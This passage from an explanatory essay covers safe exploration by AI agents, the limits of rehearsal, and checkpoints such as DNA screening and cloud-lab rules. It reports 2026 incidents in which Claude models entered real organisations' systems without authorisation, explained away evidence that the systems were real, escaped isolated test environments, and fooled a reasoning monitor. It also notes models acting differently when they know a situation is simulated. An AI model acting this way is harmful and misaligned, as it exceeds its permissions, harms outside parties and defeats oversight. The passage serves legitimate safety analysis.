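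The theorem offers little reassurance that a dangerous AI would remove itself. It doesn't specify how long destruction would take, and an experiment that destroys the AI might also harm many other people and things. An AI also doesn't have to be optimal in every conceivable environment, so it might skip dangerous experiments. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

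A cautious agent compares what it could learn from a test with what it could lose. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe button and a mysterious one. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The mysterious button gives nothing at first, but at some unknown time it may start to give 1 forever. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will, and it values each reward 10% less for every step it has to wait. Trying the mysterious button once at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward, and one more try would lower its expected score to 0.46 or less. It therefore stops trying, and will never find out if the button starts giving rewards at step 200.

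A cautious agent protects itself but chooses to limit the information it can get. Like people, an AI could have many such limits and still be very capable.

### Agents that ask before they explore

An agent can also leave dangerous exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control.

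In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. They proved that, in general, the agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is regular enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that also try to earn rewards. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning method and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

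*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an even more careful agent. Its designers can make it as unlikely as they wish to cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before, without having to define which events are bad. It too can match its mentor's performance, but its calculations are practical only for very simple models of the world.

Agents like these ask before they do something unfamiliar, which gives people a chance to refuse an experiment. The theorems don't apply to an AI built differently. The mentor also has to judge well. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person might never take a dangerous series of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an AI is about to take it.

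### Why a rehearsal may mislead

An AI that gets only one attempt at a plan can still test parts of it beforehand. Suppose a plan has five parts that must all work, and each passes 100 tests out of 100. Each part might still fail 3% of the time, since a part with that failure rate would pass 100 tests in a row about once in 20 tries. If all five parts failed that often, the plan would have a 14% chance of failing, even if the parts didn't affect one another.

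The parts of a system often affect one another. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably triggered the touchdown sensors, causing the software to shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested the parts on Earth, but they couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Mars.

A simulation can include all the parts at once, but it leaves out anything its builder didn't know about. If the AI needs an experiment because it doesn't know how people will respond, a simulation of those people will be based on the AI's own guesses. The AI can use it to find out which plan works best if those guesses are right, but not to find out whether they are right.

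### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models made the opposite mistake in 2026 and treated the real world as a test. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected.

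The models had considerable evidence that the systems were real. One investigated this at length and concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on. Another recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Anthropic was most concerned about a third model, Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed copies of that model pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

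Missing data therefore doesn't explain the mistake. Anthropic attributes it to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the models continue with their tasks. This weakens the argument that experiments would make an AI careful, because a test is of little use to an agent that explains away the result.

The incidents also show that isolation can fail because somebody got a setting wrong. It can fail in other ways too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

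One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of the models' work and missed the set containing this incident. It then searched 481 million records, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending ten minutes on each of those 9.2 million would need more than 700 working years. The wider search found no other incidents as serious.

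An AI monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, it was convinced by the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. In tests, newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation to see what its other models would do. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first stated, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Developers therefore have the same difficulty with rehearsals as an AI does, because a model may behave differently when it knows that its actions are real.

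### Where can people refuse?

To run an experiment, an AI usually needs something that belongs to other people, such as a laboratory, money, computing power or access to users. The owners can insist on approving what it does.

Laboratories have the most developed rules, at least in biology. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out, somebody has to make and test an AI's biological designs before anyone can know whether they work. Most researchers order the DNA they need from a supplier, who can check the order. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do:

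- Screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.
- Verify who the customer is.
- Report suspicious orders to the authorities.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers this stronger than the 2024 rules. Suppliers used to vouch largely for their own screening, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but a government agency will now test it. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions.

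The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a later administration can change it, and it doesn't cover laboratories that use only private money. In January 2026 two senators introduced the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules on DNA security. In an open letter in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, asked for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither the Senate bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by mid-November.

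Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

Screening offers little protection if a few suppliers don't screen and everyone knows which ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore proposes policies that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Its other goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being detected.

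### Laboratories for hire

Some companies let customers run experiments remotely in automated "cloud laboratories". An AI could order experiments from one without hands or a laboratory of its own. SIPRI (2025), a research institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that export controls are difficult to apply to such laboratories. Those controls mainly restrict goods and know-how that cross a border, while a remote customer can have work done without moving any equipment.

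The main American proposal for cloud laboratories would expand access to them. Four members of the House of Representatives introduced the U.S. Congress' *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2026* (2026) in March. The bill would connect public and private laboratories in a national network, partly to produce data for training AI models, according to NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by a US commission on biotechnology. It would also define who counts as an authorised researcher and set rules for security and data access, according to congress.wiki's *Cloud LAB Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was still in committee when the congress.wiki summary appeared.

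These rules matter more as laboratories become easier to use. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says biology has been "hard for people to really gain control over", and he worries that AI could let people with little training run dangerous experiments (Michigan Public, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, 2026). *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that the person who requests an experiment at AutoDNA, the automated laboratory in Shanghai, no longer has to supply the expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its equipment failures, so it still depended on staff who could have refused. Turner also notes that the demonstrations don't establish that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

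### Money, computing power and users

Laws against money laundering already require banks to check their customers. These checks could keep an AI from paying for equipment or workers, but they would stop only experiments that cost money. In one of the incidents that Anthropic examined, a model tried and failed to pay for a service, then found a free substitute for part of what it needed.

Computing power is easier to count than money, because large AI systems run on expensive chips in a fairly small number of data centres. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but it often can't tell what the calculations are for. Rules on biology don't solve this problem. According to the Congressional Research Service,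 the US policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research doesn't prohibit work done purely on computers unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern.

Experiments on users are the hardest for outsiders to control. In the United States, federally funded research on people generally needs approval from an ethics board, but a company that tests two versions of its own website usually doesn't. Users can't refuse a test they don't know about, and each sees only one version, so even a suspicious user has nothing to compare it with. The platform that runs the test is therefore in the best position to refuse it, unless it has let an AI make that decision.

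### Harmful experiments can look harmless

A reviewer who sees only an experiment's procedure can't tell how the result will be used. For example, a chemist who measures how quickly a compound breaks down in water gets the same number whether she wants to protect a river or poison it.

Checking the content of an order helps when it includes something recognisably dangerous, such as the DNA of a known virus. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that this check fails for new designs, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological sequence will do. They propose checking the customer instead, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules.

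A customer's intentions can be unclear too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of people who got around the biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that they were "working scientists", and it did not claim that they meant harm.

False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose suppliers receive 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and their screening flags 9 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. The suppliers then have about 1,009 orders to investigate, more than 99% of which are harmless. A reviewer who gets used to approving flagged orders may approve a dangerous one, but refusing them all would block a lot of useful research.

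Suppliers that check their customers also assume that the person they check decides what to order. When Ginkgo's scientists let GPT-5 design experiments, a supplier could have verified the scientists without learning anything about GPT-5's reasons for its designs. The scientists would have to review the designs, which takes longer the more closely they look. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 146 plates in GPT-5's first round would take about 24 hours, and reviewing all 7,502 mixtures on those plates would take about 1,250 hours.
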